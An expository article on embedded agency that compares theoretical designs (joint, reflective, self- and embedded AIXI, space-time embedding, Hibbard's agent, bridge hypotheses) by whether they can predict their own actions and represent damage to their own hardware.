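A connection between two agents' choices can change how they treat each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so an agent that sees no connection between the two choices will defect. An embedded agent that gives a probability $p$ to its opponent making the same choice expects $3p$ from cooperating and $p+5(1-p)$ from defecting. Cooperating is better if $p$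 is above 5/7, or about 71%, so two copies of one program would have good reason to cooperate.

An agent could use the same reasoning to learn where its choices come from. Identical copies of AIXItl that watch one another can't learn this, because they receive their own actions as given. An embedded agent has to predict its own actions too. Once it has a rule for how boxes control arms, it needs only a few more bits to specify which box controls its own arm. "My choices come from that computer" is then a short hypothesis that can gain probability each time the arm moves. This conclusion follows from the paper's method of weighting hypotheses, though the paper discusses similar agents rather than computers.

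For these predictions to converge to the truth, the agent's class of universes has to include the one it is in. The paper proves this for agents that use a reflective oracle. It also introduces another kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's overall prediction instead of about single machines. This oracle leaves missing probability visible, so the agent can treat it as the chance that its universe, including itself, ceases to exist. However, every agent has to start with the same weights on its hypotheses and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

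That limit may be an advantage for an agent that could be damaged. An embedded agent that plans all the way to the end replaces its self-model with the best possible policy, so, like AIXI, it assumes it will always choose well. It would value grabbing the part at 105 points even if its self-model correctly predicted random presses afterwards. An agent that plans one step and uses its self-model to predict its later actions would get the correct value of 30. The paper doesn't make this argument, and it sets aside cases in which the agent or its surroundings alter the agent's policy, such as a knock to the processor.

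Embedded agents can also trap themselves in false beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that doing anything unusual would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. It then never does anything unusual, so it never finds out it was wrong. The paper proves that for any fixed way of behaving, some set of starting beliefs would make an embedded agent behave that way. Random exploration could break the pattern, but an arm that explores at random might unplug itself.

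None of these agents can run on a real computer, and according to the paper, practical approximations will probably leave the true universe out of their hypotheses. The nearest practical counterpart is a large neural network trained on records of both actions and observations, which, like these agents, predicts the two together. It is still unknown whether such training comes close enough to the ideal for any of the guarantees to matter.

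### Designers, scores and bridges

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment altogether. In the most extreme version of their framework, space-time embedded intelligence, the world is one large computation and the agent is a group of bits in that computation's memory. An anvil that crushes the agent's hardware changes those bits, so the framework doesn't need to treat damage as a special case.

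But the theory evaluates the agent from outside. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as an extremely intelligent designer choosing an agent to put into the world. The designer would take anvils into account, but the chosen agent might avoid them by a simple reflex, with no model of itself. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the approach seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions explains much about intelligence.

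Bill Hibbard proposed a self-modelling agent in 2014 for machines that change as they gain resources. The agent learns from its own history how much long-run reward its actions have tended to bring, rather than assuming that its later self will run a particular calculation. For example, a robot arm that has received less reward after every hot afternoon can learn to avoid overheating, even if it never learns whether heat affects its motors, its camera or its choices.

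Rob Bensinger, who wrote the dialogue about AIXI, suggested in 2013 that an agent should have separate hypotheses about the physical world and about how its experience fits into that world. He called the second kind bridge hypotheses. A physical hypothesis might describe a workshop with two boxes, with no mention of "me". A bridge hypothesis would add that the agent's percepts are the signals arriving at the left-hand box, and that its choices are the results that box's processor calculates. The agent could then identify itself in its description of the world, as Perry at first failed to do in the supermarket.

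The arm could choose between bridges using the two-box test, which would favour the bridge to the left-hand box if that box runs the arm's program. The physical hypothesis would then predict what an anvil does to the left-hand box, and the bridge would turn that into a prediction that the agent's percepts and choices would end.

Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure that this is the right structure. It requires the agent to describe the world from no particular viewpoint and then find itself in the description, which they note is not how we imagine babies learning. A bridge also needs a precise rule for which activity in the transistors counts as an experience or a choice. The rule would have to still apply after repairs and upgrades, or the agent might conclude that replacing a memory chip would end its existence.

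### What each design can represent

The table compares the designs. "Embedded AIXI" is the agent from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

| Design | Does it predict its own actions? | Can it represent damage to its hardware? | Can anyone compute or approximate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Yes, together with its percepts | Its hypotheses can, but its planning assumes good choices | Not computable |
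| Reflective AIXI | Not in the usual version, though it can predict an identical agent | Yes, as a loss of control or reward, but not as a change in how it chooses | Not exactly, but a program can approach it over time |
| Self-AIXI | Yes, with a separate self-model | Yes, as a change in its behaviour, but with no link to the computer | Not exactly; a rough version has run in five environments |
| Embedded AIXI | Yes, together with its percepts | Its hypotheses can, but the theory leaves out changes to the agent's policy | Not exactly; large neural networks are a loose counterpart |
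| Space-time embedding | The theory doesn't require it to | Yes, from the designer's point of view | Not as defined, because it needs an ideal designer |
| Hibbard's agent | No, it predicts how well its actions will pay | Only through lower rewards | Hibbard intended it for finite machines |
| Bridge hypotheses | They could, if a bridge covers choices | Yes, if the bridge picks out the right computer | This is a proposal, not a finished algorithm |

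Most of the proofs concern agents with unlimited computing power, so they don't deal with the size limit. An agent whose model is much smaller than its world can't hold one complete hypothesis of that world, so it has to learn without comparing complete hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant describe one early attempt at a theory for such agents, called logical induction, which gives probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Logical induction doesn't provide a design for an agent that models its own computer.

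### Habits and circuits

An agent can predict its own actions very well without modelling the hardware that produces them. Suppose an agent controls a robot arm and always picks the heaviest part within reach. A 40-bit rule and a 1,000-bit simulation of its circuits would both predict every choice. An agent that prefers short hypotheses would favour the rule by 960 bits. With only the rule, it could predict its next move perfectly and still pull out the wrong power cord, because the rule doesn't describe its hardware.

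Tampering with the box produces choices that the rule gets wrong, but the agent can often add an exception instead of simulating the circuits. If "except when a magnet is near" takes 30 bits, the rule with that exception is still 930 bits shorter than the simulation. If every exception took 30 bits, the simulation would be shorter only if there were more than 32 kinds of tampering.

The calculation changes if the agent already needs a model of the circuits for another purpose. Suppose the arm receives detailed readings of the box's temperature and power use, and can predict them well only by simulating the processor. It has then already used the 1,000 bits needed to describe the circuits, and predicting its choices with the same simulation might take only 20 more, compared with 40 for the simple rule. Joint AIXI and embedded AIXI could save bits this way because each of their hypotheses covers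 both the readings and the choices. Self-AIXI couldn't, because it would have to describe the circuits again in its self-model. So two arms that predict their own choices equally well could differ in whether they model the box as the source of those choices.
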